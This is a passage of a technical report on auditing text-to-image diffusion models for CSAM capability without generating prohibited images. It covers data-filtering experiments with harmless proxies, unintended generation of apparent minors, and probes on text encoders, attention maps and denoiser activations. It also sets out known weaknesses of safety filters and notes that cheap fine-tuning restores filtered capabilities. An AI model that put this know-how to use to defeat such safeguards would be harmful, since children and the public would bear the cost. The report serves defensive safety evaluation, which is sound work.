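If a model needs both components, a developer might remove one of them from the training data. Thorn recommends keeping children and adult sexual content apart. In the comments to NIST, this recommendation applied to all developers, while the finished guidance directs it at open-source models. The usual proposal in public debate is to remove images of children, according to *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a report on the work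 by Creţu and colleagues.

Creţu and colleagues tested that proposal with a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognizable a person is and whether they look like a child. The team first compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in collections of captioned images. The best method found 94% of the children in a sample from CC3M, a collection of 2.3 million images. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children.

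They then trained pairs of models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, keeping everything else the same. They did this for CC3M and for LAION-Face, a collection of 34 million images containing faces. They estimated that the filter missed about 9,800 images of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. People recruited online rated how confident they were that each generated image showed a child wearing glasses.

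Filtering made the combination harder to obtain, but only slightly in practical terms:

| Filtered model trained on | Queries needed, prompts written by hand | Queries needed, prompts optimized by a program |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 12 | 9 |
| LAION-Face | 9 | 7 |

Each figure is the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. Twelve queries correspond to a success rate of a little over 22% per query. An image counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident, which is a generous criterion. A stricter one would raise the numbers, but probably not enough to stop anyone.

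Creţu and colleagues conclude from the lower figures for LAION-Face that larger training sets make filtering less effective. That may be right, but the two collections also differ in content. LAION-Face consists entirely of pictures with faces, and children made up about 2% of what remained after filtering, compared with 0.6% for CC3M. This higher share could partly explain the lower figures.

The filtered models also generated older-looking children. For the same kind of prompts, raters put the average age at 7.6 years for the unfiltered CC3M model and 15.0 for the filtered one. For LAION-Face, the averages were 7.4 and 15.4. Filtering did not remove the models' concept of a child, and an average of 15 is still well below the legal limit of 18.

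A tester should say which apparent ages a capability claim covers. A probe trained to recognize "child" from pictures of seven-year-olds might miss the teenagers that a filtered model generates. If it is trained on teenagers instead, it has to distinguish 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds, which human raters can't do reliably either.

Fine-tuning removed most of the protection. Afterwards, the filtered CC3M model needed only one more query than the unfiltered model, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra queries. The age gap shrank to about three years.

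Creţu and colleagues also looked at a case where the filter had missed nothing. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out before Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character introduced in November 2022, so its training data could not have included the character. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses, by one researcher's count. The model had learned the character from the fine-tuning data and could already generate glasses.

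Okawa and colleagues had found, less worryingly, that fine-tuning was generally not enough to teach a model new capabilities in their experiments with geometric shapes. But they were trying to correct deliberately difficult cases in which a model had generalized wrongly, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 had already learned from a huge variety of pictures and needed only one more concept. The Sprigatito result seems the better guide for a downloadable model.

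Probing the released model can therefore support the claim that it cannot produce a prohibited output now, but not the claim that it could not do so after inexpensive fine-tuning. The same caution applies to concept erasure, in which a developer tries to remove a concept from a finished model.

Children wearing glasses are a much simpler target than CSAM. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the two, so their query counts are better evidence about filtering than about the prohibited content itself.

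### Images that nobody requested

The experiments described so far concern people who want a combination. Göller and Steinebach, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, studied Category 2b in *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* (2026). They prompted six widely used image generators for erotic images, explicitly specifying adults, and produced 400,000 images. They then used age-estimation software to classify the people in them.

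All six generators produced some images of people the software classified as minors. The share was as high as 36%, according to ATHENE (2026), the German cybersecurity research centre the two researchers belong to.

The 36% is a maximum and does not describe a typical generator. It also depends on software that estimates age from appearance, which makes mistakes and may make different ones on synthetic faces than on photographs. If the software tended to underestimate the ages of young adults, the true share would be lower. Even so, the sample is large and all six generators showed the problem, so software error is unlikely to explain the whole result.

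For the component argument, this means the combination doesn't always depend on a user's request. A generator may have learned to associate sexual content with youthful faces and bodies, and would then supply the second component itself. A test for Category 2a would not measure this tendency, which has to be estimated as a rate over many ordinary requests.

The result also shows a practical weakness in propensity testing. Testing a generator like these for adult sexual content, which is supposed to be the lawful part, may produce images that appear to show minors. ATHENE warns that even unintentional possession of such images can be a criminal offence in Germany.

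### What a probe adds

Suppose a tester has gathered all the evidence the component argument requires. The model renders adult sexual content and children separately, and it combined eight out of ten harmless pairs. It can probably also combine the prohibited pair, but none of the evidence concerns that pair. The model might handle it as it handled the lizard and its colours, or as it handled the panda.

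A probe for a joint representation addresses this gap. In the panda pictures, the requested colour appeared only in the background or the lighting, so a probe that has learned to distinguish coloured pandas from ordinary pandas in coloured surroundings should give them a low score. For the prohibited pair, the probe would test whether the model's internal state assigns both concepts to one depicted person or keeps them separate.

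The answer mainly concerns Category 2a. To assess 2b, the tester would have to take readings from many ordinary requests and report how often the two concepts were bound together. For 2c, the tester has to compare the suspect model with its base, because a strong joint representation could come from general skill at composition or from specialization. A single reading of a released model cannot establish what fine-tuning could add.

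Internal evidence of this kind is still scarce. Kale and colleagues write that the use of interpretability methods to audit models for CSAM capability is unexplored. They list studying how models combine concepts internally as one direction researchers could lawfully pursue.

Component tests are still needed alongside a probe, because lawful images of each component show that the model can draw it, which a probe can't establish. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a much stronger case for capability than either does alone, though it remains an inference about an image that nobody has generated.

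## Reading the text encoder and the cross-attention maps

The text encoder and the cross-attention maps can each show that two concepts are present, but using either one to show that both concepts apply to the same subject is much harder.

### Building a probe on text vectors

The tester first chooses which layer of the text encoder to read. Encoders such as CLIP and T5 are stacks of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using the other tokens. The natural choice is the output that the denoiser receives, and some evidence suggests that earlier layers are a poor place to look for combinations of concepts. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) gave the denoiser vectors from intermediate layers in place of the final ones and examined the resulting images. In Deep Floyd, an image generator with a 25-layer T5 encoder, prompts naming one object began to produce matching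 images somewhere between layers 4 and 16. Prompts that added a colour needed layers 16 to 20, and prompts with two coloured objects needed layers 20 to 24. Images from earlier layers often had the right objects and colours in the wrong combinations, which the paper compares to a "bag of concepts".

The denoiser was trained on final-layer vectors, so a bad image from layer 12 may only mean that the denoiser could not use that layer's vectors. A linear probe might find the combination in an earlier layer. Still, finding "red" and "cup" in an early layer doesn't show that the encoder has connected them. *AEIOU* (2024) reads individual attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) in CLIP rather than whole layers, because some heads separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones better than others.

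The next choice is pooling, which combines the token vectors into one. The usual way is to average them:

ē = Σ mᵢeᵢ / Σ mᵢ

where eᵢ is the vector of token i, and mᵢ is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding.

Averaging works well for detecting a topic but badly for detecting which word modifies which. Suppose the encoder gave each word a fixed vector, with (2, 0) for "red", (0, 2) for "blue", (1, 1) for "cup" and (1, 3) for "plate". If we leave out the small words, "a red cup and a blue plate" and "a blue cup and a red plate" both average to (1, 1.5), so no probe could tell them apart. Any difference between the two averages has to come from the encoder adjusting each word's vector to its context.

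That adjustment is often small. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors for one word or expression, replaced all the others with padding, and generated an image from the result. A vision-language model then checked which objects and attributes appeared. In about 89% of 15,950 pairs of expressions, one expression's vectors carried no visible information about the other. For example, the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" produced a dog with no trace of green. These results come mainly from FLUX.1 schnell, which uses T5.

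Kaplan and colleagues also found that one or two tokens usually carry an expression's meaning. In expressions of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the expression's meaning on their own. Averaging the token vectors therefore mixes a few informative vectors with many uninformative ones.

These findings are consistent with Toker's if the information about binding is outside the noun's vector. The vector for "green" may encode which noun it modifies, or the denoiser may compute this from the whole sequence. A tester looking for a joint representation should therefore give the probe both words' vectors together, since the noun's vector alone may contain nothing about the adjective.

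After fixing the layer and pooling, the tester collects lawful sentences and trains one probe per concept, for example "red" against other colours and "cup" against other objects. A third probe tests binding. Its positives are sentences such as "a red cup and a blue plate", and its negatives use the same words with the colours swapped, so a probe that detects only the presence of "red" and "cup" will score an AUROC of 0.5. The tester should also keep some colours and objects out of training, because otherwise the probe may just memorize the phrase "red cup".

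Lawful text about each component of the prohibited pair is easy to find. Lawful text that joins them also exists, because statutes and child-protection guidance have to describe the offence, but a probe trained on it may learn to recognize legal prose rather than the combination.

### Safety classifiers that read prompt embeddings

Developers already use similar methods to filter users' requests. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network on top of CLIP's frozen text encoder to place a prompt near any blacklisted concept it contains. The dataset has 723 harmful concepts and about 226,000 prompts. For each unsafe prompt, a language model wrote a safe version by removing the unsafe concept and keeping the rest.

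On prompts that stated the concept explicitly, AUROC was 0.985 for the concepts used in training and 0.944 for 145 new ones. Comparing prompts and concepts directly in CLIP's embedding space gave only 0.697 and 0.733. The embeddings evidently contained the information, but plain distance captured it poorly.

When Liu and colleagues trained without the matched safe prompts, AUROC for the training concepts fell from 0.985 to 0.922 on explicit prompts and from 0.914 to 0.607 on prompts that used synonyms. The second drop is so large that the network probably relied on exact wording. Even with the safe prompts, AUROC fell to 0.873 and 0.749 on prompts from two other collections. Testers who report results only on their own prompts would miss this decline.

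Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, trained classifiers on averaged embeddings from the text encoders of five current generators. They graded prompts on a six-level scale for pornographic content. Accuracy was 93.0% to 93.8%, and 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts caused a false alarm. The better of two separate text classifiers reached 90.7% accuracy with 8.0% false alarms, so the generators' embeddings were somewhat more useful. However, the embedding classifiers had 5.8 to 15.8 million parameters, far more than a linear probe, so some of their success may reflect what they learned in training rather than what the encoders already represented.

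Their test set also includes difficult harmless prompts, such as one describing a round blue robot animal without ears, which resembles the cartoon character Doraemon but isn't him. A tester needs such negatives for any combination, because random harmless sentences are too easy to classify as harmless.

*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) also trains a classifier on CLIP embeddings, and edits the unsafe regions of the image when the safety score is low. In all of these systems, the classifier is used to classify requests. High accuracy at that task doesn't carry over to auditing a model's capability.

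### What a positive reading is worth

Modern text encoders represent most ordinary phrases well, including ones that the denoiser cannot render. A probe for a prohibited combination would therefore probably give a positive result on almost any generator, so a positive result provides very little information about a particular model.

Many generators also share the same frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed while the denoiser trains. An adapter that changes only the denoiser leaves the encoder's vectors unchanged, so a probe on those vectors gives the same score to a harmless base model and to a version that someone specialized for abuse. The probe therefore cannot separate Category 2a from 2c, or detect that a developer filtered the denoiser's training data.

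Two of the five generators Wang and colleagues studied use the same 7-billion-parameter encoder, although one adds a second, smaller encoder. The prompt classifiers performed almost identically on the two, with 93.2% and 93.6% accuracy for pornographic content. But when the generators ran the same set of explicit prompts, an image checker flagged 52% of one generator's pictures and 77% of the other's. Nobody could have predicted this gap from the prompt classifiers' scores. The second encoder might account for part of the gap, but the denoisers and their training data seem more likely causes.

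If the encoder failed to represent the phrase, that would be more informative, because the denoiser depends on the encoder for the content of a request. When Kaplan and colleagues found no single token that could produce an expression on its own, the expression was usually missing from the image made with the full prompt too. This is limited evidence that the encoder failed, because their method uses the denoiser to read the vectors, and the denoiser may have failed instead. A user of a downloadable model could also teach the encoder a missing phrase.

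### When fine-tuning changed the encoder

Fine-tuning often changes the encoder as well as the denoiser, and the encoder then carries information about the particular model. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected data on 63,288 image-generation adapters from a large hosting platform. The files for 13,224 of them included a detailed training recipe, and 49.5% of those recipes included training the text encoder. All 13,224 were made with one piece of training software, which accounted for 21% of the sample, so the share among all adapters may be quite different.

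A tester can run the same lawful sentences through the original encoder and the altered one and compare the vectors. If someone fine-tuned a model on pictures of one cup, the vector for "cup" might move a long way while the vector for "plate" hardly moves. The tester can apply a probe fitted to the original encoder to see which concepts the changed vectors have moved towards. This is evidence about what the fine-tuning taught, but it doesn't show that the denoiser can draw those concepts. Large changes can also spread to unrelated words, which may make the old probe invalid.

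An unchanged encoder is no reassurance, because the other half of those recipes left it alone and trained only the denoiser.

### From attention weights to a map

Cross-attention maps relate more directly to the image than the text encoder's output does. A token's map consists of its weights from softmax(QKᵀ/√d) at every image position, as *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) explains.

Suppose each key is 64 numbers long, so √d is 8. At a position where the cup is forming, the query's dot products with the keys for "red", "cup" and "table" are 16, 20 and 4. Dividing by 8 gives 2, 2.5 and 0.5. The softmax takes the exponential of each and divides it by their sum, giving weights of 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08.

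One run produces a great many maps. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers with 8 heads each, so 50 steps produce 6,400 maps for every token. The standard way to combine them is DAAM, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *What the DAAM*. It enlarges every map to the size of the image and adds them up:

D_k[x, y] = Σ F_{i,j,ℓ,k}[x, y]

Here F is the enlarged map for token k, and the sum runs over layers i, steps j and heads ℓ. Dividing by the number of maps turns the sum into an average without changing its shape. To get a definite region, DAAM keeps every pixel whose value is at least a fraction τ of the map's maximum, and τ = 0.4 worked best.

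Tang and colleagues compared the regions with outlines they drew by hand around the objects in generated images. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For common objects, the average IoU was 64.8% on realistic prompts and 60.8% on prompts with randomly swapped nouns, which describe scenes the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Treating the whole image as the object gave about 20%. The method therefore locates objects reasonably well even in strange combinations, which is encouraging for tests of composition.

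*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) measures which attention heads respond most to a concept and combines only their maps, which produces better results than averaging the maps from all heads.

### Measuring overlap

To see whether "red" applies to the cup, a tester can compare the regions for the two words. Here are two averaged maps on a 4-by-4 grid, for a picture of a red cup with a white plate to its right:

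| Row | Map for "cup" | Map for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |

With τ at 0.4, the cutoff for "cup" is 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20, which keeps the four central positions. The cutoff for "red" is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16, which keeps those four and two more on the right. The regions share four positions and together cover six, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67.

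IoU is symmetric, so it doesn't show which word's region extends beyond the other's. Here the region for "red" covers the entire region for "cup", and the remaining third of the "red" region lies on the plate.

The result also depends on τ. At τ = 0.7, the cutoffs are 0.35 and 0.28, both regions shrink to the same four positions, and the IoU rises to 1. A tester should therefore fix τ before looking at the results.

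### Whether overlap shows binding

Tang and colleagues measured overlap for thousands of word pairs in Stable Diffusion 2.0:

| Pair of words | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| Nouns joined by "and" | 38.2% |
| Unrelated words | 47.5% |
| Adjective and the noun it describes | 51.1% |
| Two words for the same thing | 66.6% |

The attention maps of words for the same thing overlap the most, so overlap is some evidence that two words share a subject. But the maps of an adjective and its own noun overlap only 3.6 percentage points more than those of unrelated words. An IoU of 0.5 for "red" and "cup" in one picture would therefore be almost no evidence that the cup is red.

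High overlap can even mean that the model failed to combine the concepts. Tang and colleagues prompted for pairs of objects, some of the same kind (a giraffe and a zebra) and some of different kinds (a cake and a bus). Similar objects had an average IoU of 46.7%, compared with 22.9% for dissimilar ones, and the model was less likely to draw both objects when they were similar. At least 72% of images contained both objects when overlap was low, compared with at most 36% when it was high. Often the maps for both words covered a single animal. A tester who found high overlap without seeing the image could not tell whether the model had combined the concepts or dropped one.

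Adjectives cause a different problem, attribute leakage, in which a property spreads to objects the adjective doesn't describe. On average, 78% of a noun's region lay inside its adjective's region, but only 62% of the adjective's region lay inside the noun's. To test whether the extra area mattered, Tang and colleagues kept a picture's layout fixed and changed only the adjective. In a picture of a rusty shovel in a clean shed, changing "rusty" to "wooden" made the shed wooden too. Changing the colour of a car also tinted the street.

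Leakage can also start in the text encoder. Kaplan and colleagues found that in "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" represented a pool table. In another prompt, a nearby mention of a bus station made "zebra" represent a zebra crossing. Comparing attention maps would not reveal this error, because the maps would correctly show where the model placed the wrong object.

The step at which a tester reads the maps also matters. In the first steps the latent is nearly pure noise, so the queries contain little information about where anything will be, and the maps are diffuse. If two maps are flat, every position passes the cutoff in both, and the IoU is 1. An average over all steps includes these early maps. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead compares how pairs of words share or separate image space at each step, and cautions that attention maps "are not ground-truth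 object masks".

Comparing overlaps within the same picture is more useful than measuring a single one. In the worked example, suppose the plate's region is the whole right-hand column. The plate and red regions share two positions and together cover eight, so the IoU for "red" and "plate" is 0.25. The gap between this and the 0.67 for "red" and "cup" is evidence that the redness belongs to the cup. The evidence becomes fairly strong if the gap persists over many starting noises and reverses when the prompt asks for a white cup and a red plate. For proxies, the tester can then decode the images and check.

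### Maps for diffusion transformers

For a version of FLUX.1, *RegionRoute* (2026) maps a phrase by averaging the image-to-text part of the joint attention matrix over layers, heads and the phrase's tokens. But this works only for words in the prompt, and adding a word changes the image.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *ConceptAttention*. The tester supplies a list of single words, such as "cup", "table" and "background", and T5 turns each into a vector. These concept vectors pass through the denoiser's layers alongside the prompt, using the same weights as the text. They attend to the image and to each other, but the image does not attend to them, so they have no effect on the picture. The map compares what the attention layer outputs for each image patch, o_x, with what it outputs for each concept, o_c:

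softmax(o_x·o_cᵀ)

Helbling and colleagues tested this on 4,276 photographs with known outlines. Their maps had an average IoU of 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for FLUX.1's ordinary attention maps and 64.6% for DAAM on SDXL. On photographs with several kinds of object, the figures were 51.4%, 27.0% and 11.0%, respectively. Their maps are clearly better for locating objects, but the outlines in crowded scenes are inaccurate enough that they could still lead to many mistakes about which object has which property.

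The method is also awkward for testing binding because the softmax runs across the concepts at each patch. If "red" and "cup" are both on the list, a patch on a red cup has to divide its weight between them. The concept vectors also attend to each other, which Helbling and colleagues suspect pushes them apart. That helps to separate a cup from a table, but it could hide that "red" and "cup" belong together. It would be safer to run each concept separately against the same background words and compare the two maps.

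Studies differ on which layer to read. Helbling and colleagues got better results from deeper layers of FLUX.1 and the best from combining layers. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion 3, another transformer, the ninth block alone located words best. It also found that padding tokens, which carry no words, attend to coherent regions when the model generates without a prompt, so a neat, object-shaped map doesn't prove that the model has understood the word. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that most such studies cover particular layers or tasks and don't explain how attention develops over the steps.

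### Attention weight and causal effect

A cross-attention map shows where a word receives weight, but not how much the word changes the picture. The layer multiplies each word's weight by that word's value vector. If "red" has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.06. A word with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2 has a contribution of length 0.6, ten times as large, although its map looks fainter.

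A tester has to intervene to measure the effect. *Seg4Diff* describes blurring the attention from image to text in one layer at a time and generating the picture again. This broke the match between prompt and picture in some layers, including those that located words best, but made little difference in others. A map from a layer where blurring made little difference could look convincing even though the attention it shows has almost no effect on the picture.

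*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) divides the computation more finely. Once the attention weights are fixed, a layer's output is the sum of contributions from each head, and each contribution can be split into a part from text tokens and a part from image tokens. Including other parts of the network, this gives 1,375 components in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The study ranks them by their effect on an attribute such as the main subject, then swaps components between two runs to see whether the attribute changes with them. A cross-attention map covers only some of these paths through the network. *DifFRACT* traces others by replacing parts of FLUX.1 with simpler networks whose features are easier to interpret, and describes the interaction between text and image in such models as still unclear.

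These experiments all require finished images, so they can validate an attention map for red cups but not for the prohibited pair.

### Maps that a tester can lawfully make

Even without the intervention, the tester must run the denoiser on a prompt that contains both words to get a U-Net's maps for them together. For the prohibited pair, such a run could itself amount to an attempted offence. Stopping after one pass reduces the risk but leaves only the maps from the noisiest step, which are the least informative because they are diffuse and overlap almost regardless of the words.

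ConceptAttention relaxes this restriction slightly. Helbling and colleagues tested it on real photographs instead of generated pictures. They encoded the photographs, added noise, and passed them through the denoiser, and they got the best results at about the middle of the noise schedule. A tester can do the same with lawful photographs of each component. But this measures how the model represents an existing picture, not whether it would generate one, and a picture of the prohibited combination would be illegal to hold.

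The method could also help with Category 2b, because the concept words need not appear in the prompt. A tester could run "an owl on a branch" many times and check whether the map for "eyeglasses" highlights the owl's face. The softmax always assigns the word some weight somewhere, so the tester would need to know what the map looks like for images known to contain no eyeglasses.

Attention maps are therefore mostly useful for proxies and single components. For a lawful prompt describing a child on a swing, the map for "child" can show whether the model attaches the word to the person or to the playground. If the map covers the playground, a probe trained on such scenes may be detecting swings rather than children.

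## Reading the denoiser's activations

The denoiser's activations depend on the same weights that generate the image, so they differ even between generators that share a text encoder. They also depend on the starting noise, so ten runs of one prompt from different noise give ten sets of activations but only one set of text vectors.

The same prompt can produce a safe image in one run and an unsafe image in another. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten images for each of 7,640 prompts describing unsafe scenes, such as violent ones, and had a vision-language model label every image. About 54% of the images were unsafe, and 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. These figures imply that at least 40% of the prompts produced both safe and unsafe images, which a filter that reads only the text could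 not tell apart. A detector that read the denoiser at step 10 reached an AUROC of 0.955 on held-out prompts, while the best text-only filter reached 0.783. The detector had trained on prompts from the same collection, which probably explains part of the gap. On prompts from a different collection, the figures were 0.877 and 0.818.

The denoiser's activations are more closely related to the generated image than text embeddings are, but they don't prove that the model can render a concept. Cross-attention carries information from the prompt into the activations, so a probe may detect the requested concept even when the model fails to draw it.

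### Evidence that activations carry meaning

Early work concentrated on the U-Net's mid-block. *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) named the space of its activations "h-space" and reported that it is linear and consistent across denoising steps. Their models generated faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms. Linearity makes a simple probe plausible because a weighted sum of activations can measure an attribute that corresponds to a single direction. But Kwon and colleagues studied h-space to edit images, so their results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

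Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained linear probes on the denoiser's activations. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 15 steps, kept 617 of them, and used other software to outline the most prominent object in each finished picture. Each probe predicted that outline from the activations of one layer at one step. They scored the match with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. At step 5 it averaged 0.84, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.72. A probe on the image decoder's attention layer, which receives only the latent, scored 0.15 at the same step. The denoiser's activations therefore contained the object's position while the latent still showed almost nothing of it.

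As a control, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of the model with random weights. The Dice score never exceeded 0.30, even at the last step. When they changed the original model's activations, the object's position in the finished picture changed accordingly, which is evidence that the model uses this information.

Other studies predict people's attributes from the activations. Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, trained linear classifiers on mid-block activations to detect eyeglasses, gender and race. With 2,000 training examples, these classifiers were more accurate than ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the same number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained similar classifiers for gender, age and race, which became more accurate as the image became cleaner.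 Age matters most for CSAM capability, but a classifier for broad age groups is too coarse to assess that capability.

*Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) found that two newer video diffusion transformers, Google's Veo3 and the open-weight Wan 2.2, represent high-level meaning. The researchers encoded real clips, added noise, ran the denoiser once and trained probes on the resulting activations, without generating any video. Until recently, researchers doubted that video diffusion models represented meaning as well as they did geometry, probably because earlier studies had used weaker generators.

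### Layer

Researchers usually read a U-Net's activations at the mid-block. *CASL*, a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, selects it because it is not directly influenced by skip connections, which carry activations from the shrinking half of the network straight to the enlarging half. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) adds that the mid-block gives steadier readings because each reduction in grid size averages out some of the random noise. It cautions that this does not prove that meaning is concentrated there.

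Another drawback of the mid-block is that skip connections let information bypass it, as *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out. Thin eyeglass frames might reach the picture mainly through these connections. The mid-block's coarse grid also makes it harder to tell where things are. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) located objects less accurately from the mid-block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 than from the blocks on either side. A tester who needs to know which person is wearing the eyeglasses should therefore also try a block from the enlarging half.

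Diffusion transformers have no equivalent of the mid-block, and the best depth to probe varies. King and colleagues measured how closely each layer's grouping of videos matched the grouping of their captions. In Wan 2.2, the match peaked about a quarter of the way through the network. Veo3 had an early peak and a late one with a dip between them, so the middle layer would have been a poor choice. Classification probes on Veo3 worked best at 70% to 80% of the depth and did much worse in the last layers.

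A badly chosen layer gives low scores even for concepts that the model draws well. The practical solution is to try every layer on harmless concepts and choose one before the real test.

### Denoising step

Coarse content can be read from the activations very early. Tinaz and colleagues predicted where the objects in a prompt would appear in the finished picture, and reached an average IoU of about 0.26 using mid-block activations from the first step. That result is modest, since Tang and colleagues, working with different images, got about 0.20 by treating the whole picture as the object. But the accuracy of Tinaz and colleagues' predictions rose in later steps and levelled off by the middle of the run, when the layout was mostly settled.

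Other measurements show roughly the same timing. Chen and colleagues' scores had nearly stopped improving by step 5 of 15. The Wukong detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.7 at the first step and peaked within ten steps. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reads activations about 20% of the way through a run, when they already show object layout although the latent is still noisy.

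Linear probes can work better partway through denoising than near the end. In Veo3, King and colleagues found that linear probes worked best at about 60% noise, while probes with an attention layer, which can select positions, worked best at about 30%. Neither kind worked well at 90%. The researchers suggest that at low noise the information becomes specific to small patches, so a simple average loses it.

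A tester also has to keep the noise level the same for positives and negatives. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) describes a 400-layer diffusion transformer whose averaged image activations predict the noise level almost perfectly. If the eyeglasses examples came from later steps than the others, a probe could reach an AUROC near 1 by measuring the noise level, and its score would drop sharply once the tester matched the steps. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) notes that the random seed also affects mid-block vectors. Each group therefore needs many starting noises, ideally the same ones for both groups.

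A tester who stops early for legal reasons loses a lot of accuracy. A detector trained on thousands of labelled runs reached an AUROC of just over 0.7 at the first step, which still means many errors.

### Pooling

A probe trained on activations averaged over positions needs few training examples and is unaffected by small shifts in layout, so it suits concepts that fill the picture, such as a painting style. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that clusters of mid-block activations for different artists stayed separate at all the noise levels it examined.

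Averaging across positions hurts detection of small or local concepts more. In the Wukong detector, replacing attention with a plain average lowered AUROC from 0.955 to 0.865. A tester can check for this problem by cropping or enlarging the object. If the score depends heavily on the object's size, the average is diluting its signal. Reading every position separately avoids this but gives the probe other shortcuts. *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (2025) reports that U-Net activations encode their own location in the grid. Since most portraits put the eyes in the same place, a probe for eyeglasses could learn that location instead.

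### Prompted or unprompted input

A prompted run most closely matches what a user would do, and Tinaz and colleagues predicted layouts more accurately from the pass that received the prompt than from a parallel pass without it. But the prompt already specifies the concept, so a probe that has learned to detect the prompt's content will give a high score even when the finished picture lacks the concept. The tester should look for such runs among harmless examples.

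The alternative is to add noise to existing pictures and give the denoiser no informative text. King and colleagues gave every clip the prompt "A video of a scene" so that the text could not reveal the label, and an empty prompt worked about as well. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also withholds the class label from the model and trains a separate linear classifier for each layer and noise level.

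A tester can use lawful photographs of each component, as with ConceptAttention, but the result shows only whether the model recognizes the component. A model could distinguish eyeglasses from bare faces without being able to draw good eyeglasses. The Gaussian probing of Suriyakumar and colleagues uses neither a prompt nor a picture.

### Linear or nonlinear probe

*From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) explains that held-out performance measures the information that one class of predictor can extract. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the activations contain. When Liu and colleagues removed the feed-forward layers from the Wukong detector, its AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.781.

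A nonlinear probe can find more than a linear one, but its success is harder to attribute to the diffusion model. Attention probes on Veo3 had 6 million parameters, compared with 1 million for the linear probes. King and colleagues argue that size alone does not explain the attention probes' advantage, because it largely disappeared at 90% noise in the early and middle layers. This is reasonable evidence, but testing the probe on a randomized copy of the model, as Chen and colleagues did, is a more direct check. If the probe does nearly as well on the randomized copy, it has learned the task on its own. A tester should start with a linear probe and try a larger one only if the first fails on concepts that the model can generate.

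### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests only for the concept the tester chose. A sparse autoencoder, trained without labels, breaks activations down into thousands of features, and the tester then works out what each feature represents.

The tester first collects a large number of activation vectors h. An encoder turns each one into a longer list of coefficients s, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original:

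s = ReLU(W_enc(h − b)), h′ = W_dec·s + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature vector, so h′ is a weighted sum of features. Training minimizes

‖h − h′‖² + λ·Σ|sᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero, and λ sets its strength.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and b = 0, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild h perfectly with coefficients 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds h perfectly, with a coefficient of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If vectors like h are common, training will favour the single feature. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients, which has a similar effect.

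The example also shows a risk in using an autoencoder to look for a joint representation. Suppose (1, 0) stands for blond hair and (0, 1) for eyeglasses. If the two often appeared together in its training data, the autoencoder may learn a combined feature even if the diffusion model encodes them separately. If they rarely appeared together, the autoencoder may have no combined feature even though the diffusion model can draw the combination.

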